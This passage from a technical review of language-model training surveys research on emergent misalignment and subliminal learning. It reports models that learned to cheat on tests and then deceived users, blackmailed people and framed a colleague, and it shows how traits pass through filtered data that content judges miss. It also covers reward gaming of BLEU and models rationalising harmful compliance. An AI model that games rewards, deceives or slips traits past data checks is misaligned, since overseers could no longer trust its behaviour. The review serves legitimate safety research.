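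Later work has reproduced the effect in several model families, in models that reason step by step, and with other training data. Tan and colleagues produced some misalignment by training on unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced broad misalignment from the insecure code, from examples of reward hacking and from the unusual tastes, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour in each case. For the insecure code, a similar-looking prompt that didn't mention any flaw did not produce this reduction.

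This pattern suggests that the model infers something about the kind of assistant that would write these responses, and that the prompt can supply a different explanation for them. The result also depends on the model's earlier training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment was broad but uneven across questions. A model's activations on a test question before fine-tuning partly predicted how badly it would answer afterwards.

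Emergent misalignment can also follow RL. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that the model had to cheat to pass. The models that learned to cheat also became more likely to deceive users, blackmail people and frame a colleague. When the training prompt described the cheating as acceptable, models cheated without becoming broadly misaligned. In an earlier replication by Golechha and colleagues (2026), such prompts had no measurable benefit, so their effect may depend on the model or the task.

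Jose and Stastny then tried to get the same protection from midtraining. They wrote about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. After training on them, the model described reward hacking more favourably and defended this view when challenged. But RL then made it more misaligned than the cheating models that had not been trained on the documents. Its individual runs scored from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models, where higher is worse.

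Documents did work when the researchers used them to link reward hacking to consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. Learning to cheat made the model's answers more consequentialist after this training, though it had hardly changed the model's ethical reasoning before. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an old one, such as the one between cheating and being a bad assistant. The cheese experiment fits this explanation, since few models would already associate cream cheese with affordability as a general value. The explanation is tentative because it rests on one model and one set of programming tasks.

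### Traits that the training text does not show

A developer who reads insecure code can at least see that something is wrong with it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found an effect that no reader would notice, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

1. Tell a teacher model that it loves cats.
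2. Ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard any response that contains anything besides numbers and separators.
4. Train a student model on the remaining responses with SFT, without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), two student models trained on the same million sequences from a cat-loving copy of Qwen2.5-7B. The student that was also a Qwen2.5-7B model then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The other, a Llama 3.1 8B model, named cats in only a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training.

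The mathematics explains why the relationship between the models matters. Suppose the student starts with weights w, and the teacher got its trait from a small change d, so that its weights are w + d. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd, where J is a matrix that records how each output changes with each weight. If training minimizes the squared difference between their outputs, one small step changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's change is

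η dᵀJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖²

which is never negative. Training on any of the teacher's outputs, even numbers, therefore moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it where it is in that direction. A model with different weights has a different J, so this guarantee disappears. Cloud and colleagues' own theory likewise assumes that teacher and student begin with the same weights. It doesn't say how much of a particular trait will pass between them.

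*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a more concrete account. The teacher's preference for cats shifts its activations in some direction, which also slightly changes which numbers it generates. Learning a similar shift helps the student predict those numbers and also gives it a preference for cats. Adding such a direction to a model's activations improved its predictions most reliably on text from the same model, which would explain why transfer to other models is weaker.

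Weaker transfer is still possible between unrelated models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small Pythia and OLMo models on number sequences. They counted how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and measured how much the student's probability of naming that animal had risen in those cases. In the table, "initial weights" means the random weights before pretraining.

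| Teacher and student | Students above every control (%) | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Pythia, different in both | 19 | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86 | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different training text | 37 | 2.1 |
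| OLMo, different initial weights, same training text | 48 | 3.4 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14 | 2.5 |

The simple theory fits the Pythia results fairly well, but in OLMo, sharing the training text helped slightly more than sharing the initial weights. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so ordinary training might transfer less.

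Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect was an artifact of LoRA, a common method that adds a small set of weights to a model and trains only those. But Tang and colleagues have since produced it while training all of a model's weights. Nief and colleagues also found that the trait can depend on the prompt used in training, which resembles the results on inoculation. In one experiment, they trained a Qwen model with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. The model then named wolves in 97.9% of its answers with that prompt and in 0.9% with Qwen's usual prompt.

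### Why checking the meaning of the data is not enough

Developers often filter training data with a judge that looks for bad content. Such a judge would pass the number sequences, since they contain none. The same problem can arise with ordinary prose. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in words and then had it answer general instructions. A student built on the same base model improved at counting letters by 16.8 percentage points after training on those answers, while a control student trained on an ordinary teacher's answers didn't improve.

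It therefore helps to know which model wrote the data and how its developers had trained it. Using a teacher from another model family reduces the risk for number sequences, but probably reduces it less for prose, since other researchers have passed preferences between families through filtered text. Statistical checks might catch some cases that a judge that reads for meaning misses. When Tang and colleagues replaced a Pythia teacher's numbers with random ones with the same frequencies, students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference. For OLMo the figure was only 5% to 36%, so a check of number frequencies would miss much of the signal there.

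Some training methods also give the student the teacher's probability for every possible next token. The student can learn from the probabilities of animal names even if no animal appears in the text. Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage with this kind of training when the teacher and student came from the same model. Filtering the text doesn't remove those probabilities, so a developer would have to check them separately or test the student after training.

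### What a low loss leaves open

In the shipping experiment, a model could answer every ambiguous example correctly by following the charter or by choosing the cheapest crew, so either motive could produce an equally low loss on those examples. Even the conflicting examples would barely have raised the average loss. If a charter-following model gave the cheapest crew a probability of 0.1 in those examples, its loss on the choice of crew would be 2.3 for each one. Because they made up only 2% of the data, the average would rise by 0.046.

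Comparing losses between runs can also mislead. An inoculation prompt lowers the loss before any training, because it makes the responses less surprising. A student that predicts its teacher's numbers well may have a low loss and an unwanted trait that helped lower it. Exact-token training can therefore teach a model much more than the tokens, but the loss doesn't show what else the model learned. Similarly, a high reward doesn't show which motive a model has when several motives would lead to the same reward.

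A better test puts the model in situations where the lessons it might have learned would lead to different behaviour. Asking the model about its values is a poor substitute. Baines and colleagues trained one charter model with the conflicting examples and one without. The two models recited and endorsed the charter about equally in conversation, but one followed it 90% of the time and the other 13%.

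## Imitating one answer compared with rewarding any correct answer

Much of the debate over which kind of target generalizes better goes back to *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on a card game and a navigation task. Later researchers have mostly accepted the measurements but disputed the explanation, arguing that the SFT models had poorer data or too little training.

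### The original experiments

In the card game, the model receives four cards and must write an equation that uses each card once and equals 24. A hand can have several solutions. SFT trained the model to reproduce one of them, while RL rewarded any valid equation. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. In the navigation task, the model learned to follow a route using compass directions such as "north", but the test required relative ones such as "left".

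Both methods started from the same Llama-3.2-Vision-11B model, which had already had some SFT, and used the same amount of computation. The table gives success rates under the new rules. For navigation, the rate is the percentage of individual steps that were correct.

| Task | Before | After further SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, shown in images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
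| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, shown in images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The damage from SFT is more striking than the gains from RL. The pattern was similar when the pictures changed instead of the rules. After training on black cards, the success rate on red cards rose from 23.6% to 41.2% with RL and fell to 13.7% with SFT.

The gains from RL in the card game depended on letting the model revise its answer after a verifier commented on each attempt. With ten rounds of checking, RL improved the score under the new rule by 6.0 points, but with one round it improved it by only 0.5. RL also needed some SFT first. Without it, the base model wrote long, disorganized responses that the verifier couldn't score, and every run failed. But if too much SFT had made the model settle on the old rule, RL couldn't restore its performance on new ones.

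### What the SFT models had memorized

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), Lin, Sang and colleagues repeated the card game and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer with "up", "down", "left" or "right". When the prompt gave the moves new names, such as numbers or letters, neither model solved any of the puzzles.

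The models might have lost the ability to solve puzzles, or they might have been ignoring the new names. To find out which, the researchers built a fake test in which the prompt gave the new names but the scoring program accepted only the old ones. Qwen solved 93% of these puzzles and Llama 90%, so the models could still solve puzzles but had learned to ignore a part of the prompt that never changed during training.

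Lin and colleagues kept the same loss in their remedy but changed the training data. In each training example, they replaced the four commands with random words and explained in the prompt what those words meant. They also tried training on responses that included step-by-step reasoning. The harder puzzles had a larger grid and two boxes instead of one. The table gives Qwen's success rates in percent.

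| Training | Moves renamed as numbers | Harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on moves alone | 0 | 19 |
| SFT on moves, varied commands | 89 | 9 |
| SFT with reasoning | 80 | 28 |
| SFT with reasoning, varied commands | 98 | 40 |
| RL after a short SFT stage | 69 | 10 |

Varying the commands fixed the problem with new names but didn't help with harder puzzles, which needed the reasoning. Combining the two beat RL on nearly every test with both models. The main exception was a five-card version of the card game, where Llama succeeded 37% of the time after RL and 23% after SFT.

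The comparison with RL is less fair than it looks. The reasoning examples came from a Qwen3-8B model that the researchers had first trained on each task with RL, so the SFT models benefited from RL indirectly. The RL baseline was also weak in places, with Llama solving only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles after RL. The Sokoban reward gave full credit only for the move an expert program had chosen, even if another move would also have led to a solution, so only the card game tested a reward for any correct answer.

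### Giving SFT as many responses as RL

A model usually trains on far more text in RL than in SFT, because in RL it writes several responses to each question. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested how much this matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,400 mathematics questions and tested it on 12 benchmarks in other areas, including science, planning and Chinese-language exams. RL with eight responses per question raised its average score there from 33.8 to 43.8.

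For SFT, they first used one correct response per question. Some responses came from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and others from the Qwen2.5-7B model they had just trained with RL. The SFT models did about as well as the RL model on mathematics but worse outside it. The best SFT model, which was trained on a mixture with 70% of the responses from the RL model, scored 40.1.

They then increased the number of responses. Matching the number of correct responses that RL had used for each question, 39,623 in total, brought SFT to just below the RL score. Matching the total number of responses, right and wrong, raised it to the RL score.

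| Training | Responses | General score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.8 |
| RL | – | 43.8 |
| SFT, one correct response per question from Qwen3-14B | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT, one correct response per question from the RL-trained model | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT, total matched, from Qwen3-14B | 138,264 | 36.7 |
| SFT, total matched, from the RL-trained model | 138,264 | 43.7 |
| SFT, total matched, 90% from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B | about 138,000 | 44.4 |

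This is good evidence that the exact-token loss doesn't prevent broad generalization. It is weaker evidence that developers can do without RL, since the responses that worked came mostly from a model already trained with RL. Using nine times as many responses from Qwen3-14B added less than two points.

The 90/10 mixture's lead over RL is also small, at 0.6 points. The sampling error in the difference between the two scores is about as large, even without counting variation between training runs. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5. It seems safest to say that SFT matched RL.

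Differences in answer format may explain some of the original gap. Questions in MMLU-Pro, one of the benchmarks, have up to ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. The RL model scored 45.7%, but the model trained on single responses from Qwen3-14B scored 1.1%. A score that far below chance suggests that the scoring program often couldn't find an answer in the response. MMLU-Pro and a variant of it account for about 70% of the gap between the two models' average scores.

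Of the 138,264 responses, 98,641 ended in a wrong answer. SFT trained the model to imitate these responses, which RL would make less probable, yet adding them improved the general score. Hou and colleagues suggest that they helped because most of their steps were sound. Two language models judged the reasoning correct or mostly correct in 91% and 82% of a sample of wrong responses, and a manual check found few errors in these judgments. Replacing about 10,000 of the wrong responses with new correct ones didn't improve the score (43.4 against 43.7).

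More computation alone doesn't explain the improvement. Three passes over the 39,623 correct responses took nearly as much computation as one pass over the full set, but produced a lower general score. The additional responses must have contained something useful that the correct ones lacked.

### Rare solution methods

Hou and colleagues think the missing element was rare problem-solving methods. They had Qwen3-32B label the methods in each response and found 138, from basic arithmetic to the pigeonhole principle. A few were very common and many were rare. In the set with one response per question from the RL-trained model, 101 methods appeared at least 100 times, compared with 132 in the set with eight responses per question.

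Models trained on the larger sets used rare methods more often on the general benchmarks, and more of the responses that used them were correct. The larger amount of data alone could explain this, so the researchers also built a training set from responses that used only the common methods. On MMLU-Pro, the model trained on that set used rare methods 455 times, 40 of them in correct responses. The model trained on the full range of methods used rare ones 550 times, 108 in correct responses.

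This control makes it fairly likely that rare methods in the training data lead to rare methods in use. It is weaker evidence of how much rare methods contribute to the overall score, because it counts methods instead of comparing accuracy across the benchmarks. A language model also assigned the labels, and it may group methods differently from a mathematician.

### A theorem about coverage

The paper supports this explanation with a theorem about a model with a single attention layer. Each question has K correct answers, and each answer has its own clue in the prompt. During training, the model learns how much attention to give each clue. One answer is common in the SFT data and the others are rare. The reward in RL is the total probability of all K correct answers.

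After one large training step, both models almost always answer the training questions correctly. The RL model gives each of the K correct answers a probability of about 1/K. SFT strengthens the link to each clue roughly in proportion to how often its answer appeared, so the SFT model relies mainly on the clue for the most common answer. That is enough in training, where this clue is always available.

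The test removes all the clues but one, so only one answer is correct. The theorem then gives these results as K becomes large:

- The RL model's error is at most proportional to 1/K³, whichever clue remains.
- The SFT model does equally well on answers that made up at least 1/log K of the training answers to that question.
- On answers that made up at most 1/K, the SFT model is right at most half the time.

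At most log K answers to a question can meet the second condition, because the shares of all its answers add up to 1. If K is 100, an answer needs a share of about 22%, and no more than four answers can have that. The guarantee therefore covers only a few of the possible methods, however large the training set is.

Collecting more responses from the same source also makes a rare method appear more times without changing its expected share. For a single question, one response usually shows only one or two methods, while eight responses can include others.

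The proof also favors RL by using the exact gradient, which includes even correct answers that a model might never sample in real training. The theorem explains why imitating a narrow set of answers can fail on new problems, but it probably overstates how evenly RL learns the different correct answers.

### Training time, data quality and model size

Other failures of SFT may come from stopping too early. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked reasoning from Qwen3-32B, keeping only responses with correct answers. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics, only slightly better at coding and science, and worse at following instructions. This pattern is behind the slogan that SFT memorizes.

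They then continued to eight passes. Scores outside mathematics often fell at first, then recovered and passed the starting point. By the end, accuracy had risen from 37.5% before training to 55.1% on a coding benchmark, and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions. Response length was a rough indicator of progress. Responses became very long during the dip, when the model kept exploring unproductive paths, and shortened as performance recovered.

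Repetition helped here, which seems to conflict with the result from Hou and colleagues. With the same number of training steps and examples per step, eight passes over about 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on the science questions, while one pass over about 20,000 gave 46.8%. The results may differ because long reasoning from a stronger model is harder to learn than text from an RL-trained version of the same model, so it needs more passes. Variety still helped when the number of passes was equal, since eight passes over the full set reached 63.3%.

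Data quality also affected the results. When Ren and colleagues trained the model on short human-written solutions of mixed quality to the same problems, accuracy fell to 20.4% on coding and 38.4% on science, both below the untrained model. Training on long reasoning about a simple arithmetic game raised accuracy from 77.8% to 91.5% on one set of mathematics problems and to 43.8% on coding. The game teaches very little mathematics, so the model probably learned general habits such as checking its work and going back after a mistake.

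Such habits seem to require a capable starting model. When trained on the same mathematics data, Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less than the 14-billion-parameter model, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse. The smallest model still wrote long responses, which suggests that it had copied the style of the reasoning without learning to use it.

In a comparison using the same starting model, questions and number of updates, SFT beat RL on all five reasoning benchmarks. Ren and colleagues don't conclude that SFT is better in general, because they hadn't matched the total computation and RL is sensitive to the design of the reward. SFT also learned from a larger model's worked solutions, whereas RL learned only from the model's own attempts.

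### Losses that count synonyms as correct

A developer can also change the token loss so that several words count as right, without using RL. Štefánik, Kadlčík and Sojka (2022) describe an early version for machine translation in *Soft Alignment Objectives for Robust Adaptation of Language Generation*. They studied models that become worse at translating other material when they specialize in one field, such as law. They suspected that ordinary training causes some of this forgetting by repeatedly penalizing valid synonyms that are rare in the new field.

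Štefánik and colleagues use a separate language model to measure how similar each possible token is to the words of the reference translation. Their training target gives some credit to every similar token, and they add this loss to the ordinary one. The method prevented much of the forgetting while keeping the gains in the new field. In one version, the model learned from translations it had sampled itself instead of from the reference text. They found that exposing a model to its own output could by itself make it more robust, so the wider target may not explain all of the benefit.

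In *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, Zhang and colleagues tested a summed loss over sets of synonyms. Models trained this way agreed more closely with human similarity judgments, their representations worked better for sorting and grouping short texts, and they did better on multiple-choice science questions. They did no better than ordinarily trained models on tests of common sense, perhaps because these tests depend less on the meanings of individual words.

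The main drawback was worse text prediction. Perplexity, the exponential of the average token loss, was about one to two points higher than after ordinary training on the same data, though close to that of the original model. For the nouns, verbs and adjectives that the new loss covered, perplexity was lower than after ordinary training, which is surprising because that loss doesn't favour the exact word over its synonyms.

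To check whether the benefit came only from emphasizing these words, Zhang and colleagues trained other models with the ordinary loss but gave the same words five times the usual weight. Those models predicted the exact words better but matched human similarity judgments less well, so predicting a word better didn't improve how the model represented its meaning. Applying the summed loss to just one word per text worked about as well as applying it to all of them. The training may therefore adjust the model's representations in a general way more than it teaches separate sets of synonyms.

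Iyer and colleagues' results give less support for changing the loss. They trained Llama-3-8B on comments and abstracts, using either synonyms or more general words as alternatives to nouns, such as "dessert" for "cake". One approach changed the loss, and another kept the ordinary loss but added copies of each sentence with the noun replaced. They then fine-tuned every model on seven classification tasks. The most successful variant, which used the replaced nouns with the ordinary loss, was best or close to best on four of them.

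The changed loss also gave unstable results. On a task with three possible answers, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, five of the 16 models trained with it scored between 33% and 37%, roughly what guessing would give. The best model trained with the changed loss scored 82.8%, compared with 87.2% for the best model given ordinary training. In contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that the summed loss beat replacement words. The results may differ because the loss that Iyer and colleagues used penalizes a model for neglecting any word in the set, including poor substitutes.

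### From reasoning to safety

These experiments mostly measure reasoning and language skill, so any conclusion about refusals or honesty is an inference. Ren and colleagues did measure safety, and it got worse while reasoning improved. After training on mathematics with long reasoning, all three models they tested gave harmful answers to harmful requests more often. Training on the same problems and final solutions without the long reasoning reduced safety much less.

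The models had started to produce reasons to comply, such as that a request was for educational purposes. A search found this kind of phrasing in 67.3% of responses after training with long reasoning, 31.0% after training without long reasoning, and 6.3% before training. The researchers suggest that the models had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles and treated their own refusals as obstacles. If so, the habit generalized well, but in a way the developers didn't want.

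The finding that wrong answers can help is also unlikely to carry over to refusal training. A mathematics response with a wrong answer may still contain many useful steps, but careful reasoning about a dangerous request does not make up for then supplying the instructions.

The result on fixed prompts seems more likely to apply. Liu and colleagues found that refusals could come to depend on the formatting around a prompt even when training used RL, which resembles how the Sokoban models treated an unchanging instruction. An easy test would be to vary the system prompt and formatting in refusal data while keeping the requests and responses the same.

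## Word overlap compared with learned judges as a reward

When no program can check whether an answer is correct, a developer can reward a response for sharing words with a reference text or for scoring well with a reward model. Testing both rewards with the same RL algorithm is a fairer way to compare token-level and meaning-level targets than comparing SFT with RL.

### How BLEU scores a text

BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002 for translation, counts n-grams, or sequences of n consecutive words. Let pₙ be the share of the response's n-grams that also appear in the reference. A repeated n-gram counts only as often as the reference contains it. The usual score is

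BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP penalizes short responses. It equals 1 if the response is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the length of the response and r the length of the reference. If there are several references, an n-gram can match any of them.

Suppose the reference is "Do not take this medicine with alcohol". The correct paraphrase "You must avoid alcohol while using this drug" shares two words with it but no pair of consecutive words, so p₂ and the score are both zero. (Many programs add a small correction to avoid exact zeros.) "Do take this medicine with alcohol" has the opposite meaning but scores 0.67, based on n-gram shares of 6/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3 and a length penalty of 0.85.

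ROUGE, a similar measure for summaries, counts how many of the reference's n-grams appear in the response.

### How a reward model learns from preferences

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained reward models to judge summaries of Reddit posts. They started with a language model that already wrote summaries and added an output layer that produces a single number. People chose the better of two summaries of the same post, and the researchers trained the model on these choices with the usual loss for preference pairs. If the preferred summary scores 2 points higher than the other, the model in effect gives it an 88% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.13, compared with 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

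The trained reward model scores a summary using only the post and the summary itself, so it doesn't need a reference summary. It was sensitive to some changes in meaning. When the researchers swapped the roles of people in reference summaries, the larger of two reward models scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. It was also biased towards longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time.

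### From overlap scores to human preferences

Early researchers used RL to optimize BLEU directly, because they judged translation systems by BLEU but ordinary training optimized the probability of each token. *RIVAL* (2025) traces this work to Ranzato and colleagues in 2016 and Edunov and colleagues in 2018. Summarization researchers did the same with ROUGE, until *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) compared ROUGE scores with human ratings of 2,500 summaries and found that ROUGE could hardly identify the summaries people liked.

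Stiennon and colleagues then compared the two kinds of reward directly. They sampled many summaries of each post, kept the one with the highest score, and asked people to judge it. As they chose from more samples, the quality of the summaries picked by ROUGE peaked sooner and at a much lower level than that of the summaries picked by the reward models. Because they only selected among finished summaries, the experiment doesn't show exactly what RL on ROUGE would have produced.

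ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It agreed with people's choices about 57% of the time on summaries from SFT models, but only about 50% of the time, or chance level, on summaries from models trained with human feedback. But when Stiennon and colleagues used RL to optimize heavily against an early learned reward model, the summaries eventually got worse, and the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences.

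More recent translation work shows how much the choice of reward matters. In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained the same models with the same RL algorithm and changed only the reward. One reward was BLEU, and another was COMETKiwi, a model trained on human ratings that scores a translation by comparing it with the source sentence, without a reference translation. The table gives the results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model translating English into Chinese. The researchers used XCOMET, another learned measure, only for testing.

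| Reward | BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 15.9 | 52.1 | 67.1 |
| BLEU | 33.7 | 60.6 | 65.7 |
| COMETKiwi | 24.3 | 69.8 | 76.9 |
| Both added together | 36.3 | 65.1 | 72.1 |

In one case, training on BLEU more than doubled the BLEU score but slightly lowered XCOMET. The 7-billion-parameter model shows gaming more clearly. On Chinese to English, training on BLEU raised its BLEU score from 18.2 to 23.6 but lowered COMETKiwi from 68.3 to 65.4 and XCOMET from 85.0 to 82.1. COMETKiwi and XCOMET are both based on human ratings and may share some errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a human evaluation. Still, *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (2024) also found that a learned reward produced better translations than BLEU, though it required more computation.

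Models can also game learned measures. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes translation models that wrote long, repetitive text, which BLEURT, a learned measure, did not penalize. BLEU probably would have, because the extra words match nothing in the reference.

### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *BLEUBERI* that, despite this history, BLEU worked surprisingly well as a reward for training a general assistant, where a request can have thousands of good answers.

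They first tested BLEU as a judge on 889 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare replies from two models. They had other language models write reference answers, then checked how often users had preferred the reply with the higher BLEU score.

| Way of choosing the better reply | Agreement with users (%) |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from a 0.5-billion-parameter model | 60.9 |
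| Always choose the longer reply | 65.1 |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5 |
| BLEU, five references from strong models | 74.2 |
| 8-billion-parameter reward model | 76.7 |
| 27-billion-parameter reward model | 77.6 |

The last figure comes from the paper's results section, while its introduction gives 75.6%. The higher figure seems more likely to be correct, since the 27-billion-parameter model also ranks above the smaller one on a standard test of reward models. BLEU was therefore between 1.4 and 3.4 points behind, and each figure has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. Always choosing the longer reply gets 65%, so much of the agreement is less impressive than it looks.

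For training, Chang and colleagues collected 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, and kept the 5,000 on which the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. They used GRPO, an RL algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, with eight responses per prompt. In one set of runs, the reward was BLEU with a single reference per prompt, and in another it was the score from the 8-billion-parameter reward model. The table gives average scores on four instruction-following tests, judged by GPT-4.1 mini.

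| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, as many steps as RL | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| RL with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| RL with the reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

When trained with BLEU as the reward, Qwen2.5-7B scored within 1.3 points of its score with the reward model. The whole gap comes from MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions. On the other three tests combined, the BLEU-trained model scored slightly higher. The gap was larger for the 3-billion-parameter model.

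After one pass, SFT was well behind both kinds of RL on Qwen2.5-7B. When trained for as many steps as RL (third row), it did about as well as RL with the reward model, and on the smaller Qwen model it beat both kinds of RL. As in the reasoning experiments, much of RL's apparent advantage came from more training. On these tests, the exact-token target was about as good as the meaning-level one.

The BLEU-trained model also did well on other measurements. It had the highest automatic fact-checking score on two of three sets of factual questions, and nearly tied with the model trained on the reward model on the third. Two of the paper's authors compared 120 pairs of responses without knowing which model had written them, and judged the BLEU-trained model's response at least as good in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases. Those figures count ties as successes for the BLEU-trained model, so they don't establish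 that the models were equally good.

### Why BLEU may have worked, and where it fails

In this setup, BLEU only has to score the better responses above the worse ones more often than not, among eight responses to the same prompt. In one example from the paper, a user asked for the world's population in 2000 in both Ukrainian and English. The reply that used the requested headings and gave 6.1 billion in both languages matched more of the reference than one that gave 5.1 billion in its English half. A long reply can match the reference in many places, so the score can reflect format, language and facts even though much of the wording differs.

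Strong references are part of the explanation, because they make the reward favor a stronger writer's choices. BLEU with a weak model's references was a worse judge than length alone. In training, however, stronger references did not consistently produce better results. In shorter runs with 1,000 prompts, references from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave an average score of 42.4, and references from the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave 41.9. Gemini 2.5 Pro's references gave 34.6, barely above the untrained model. Length is a likely reason, because Gemini's references averaged about 670 tokens and the training runs cut responses off at 512.

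BLEU was a better judge when it had several references to compare against, as one would expect if they cover more acceptable wordings. But training didn't require more than one. In the shorter runs, five references per prompt gave 44.2, compared with 45.3 for the dataset's own single reference.

The choice of prompts mattered more. Training on the 1,000 prompts with the lowest initial BLEU scores produced the score of 45.3, while training on random prompts produced 40.7. Prompts on which the model already scored well produced 33.4, slightly below the score before training. BLEU seems useful when a response has obvious faults to correct, and much less useful for choosing between good responses. This fits the finding that ROUGE agreed less with people as summaries improved.

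BLEU fails most clearly on mathematics. BLEU scores agreed poorly with users' judgments on mathematics and reasoning questions, which Chang and colleagues attribute to the many ways of writing the same expression. For example, "1/2" and "0.5" are equal but don't match. BLEU can also give a wrong answer a high score, which may be worse. If a 100-word solution copies the reference but ends with the wrong number, the four n-gram shares are 99/100, 98/99, 97/98 and 96/97, and the BLEU score is 0.99. Refusals could have a similar problem, since one word can separate a warning from an instruction, but the four tests measured helpfulness, not safety.

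### Did the runs last long enough to show gaming?

The models probably hadn't gamed BLEU in any serious way by the end of training, since scores from an independent judge rose along with the reward. But each main run made only one pass through 5,000 prompts, or 40,000 sampled responses, and Chang and colleagues say they didn't fully explore training time. The translation models whose BLEU scores rose while the learned measures fell had trained on about 105,000 responses. They were also fairly good translators to begin with, which left less room for real improvement.

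BLEU may stop helping sooner than the reward model, but the evidence is slight. With 1,000 prompts, training scored 45.3 with BLEU as the reward and 44.1 with the reward model. With 5,000 prompts, the scores were 44.6 and 45.9. Differences this small could be due to chance, and the larger set also contained easier prompts, which suit BLEU less. A longer run with regular comparisons between BLEU and human ratings would test this much better.

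After training on BLEU, Qwen2.5-3B began 51.6% of its responses with "Certainly!", and after training on the reward model it often began with "Sure!". Fewer than 1% of the references contained "Certainly!", so writing it added almost nothing to the model's BLEU score. Chang and colleagues think that RL amplified a slight tendency the model already had. If so, a strange habit after RL doesn't always come from a flaw in the reward.

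### Rewarding reasoning by the probability of a reference answer

Another group of methods needs a reference answer but no separate judge. In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) have the model write its reasoning z and then an answer. They replace that answer with the reference y*, run the text through the model again, and compute

r = (1/|y*|) Σ p(y*ₜ | x, z, y*<t)

which is the average probability of the reference's tokens, where |y*| is their number. They then subtract the same average computed without any reasoning, so that the model gets no credit for answers it could have guessed.

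This target rewards a chain of reasoning only for how likely it makes the exact reference answer. Two chains with no words in common therefore earn the same reward if they make that answer equally likely.

Averaging the token probabilities limits the effect of one unexpected word. Suppose the reference answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, and the first is low because the model would have used a synonym. Raising that token to 0.05 multiplies the probability of the whole answer by five but moves the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. When Yu and colleagues replaced the average with a reward based on the whole answer's probability, accuracy on a set of theorem-based science questions fell from 55.4% to 33.5%, below the untrained model's 41.4%.

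With the average, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 40.9 to 53.6 across seven reasoning tests, while RL with a rule-based verifier reached 52.6. The comparison favoured the new method because the training questions came from outside mathematics, where such verifiers often reject correct answers because of their wording. Adding the probability reward to a verifier on mathematics questions gave mixed results.

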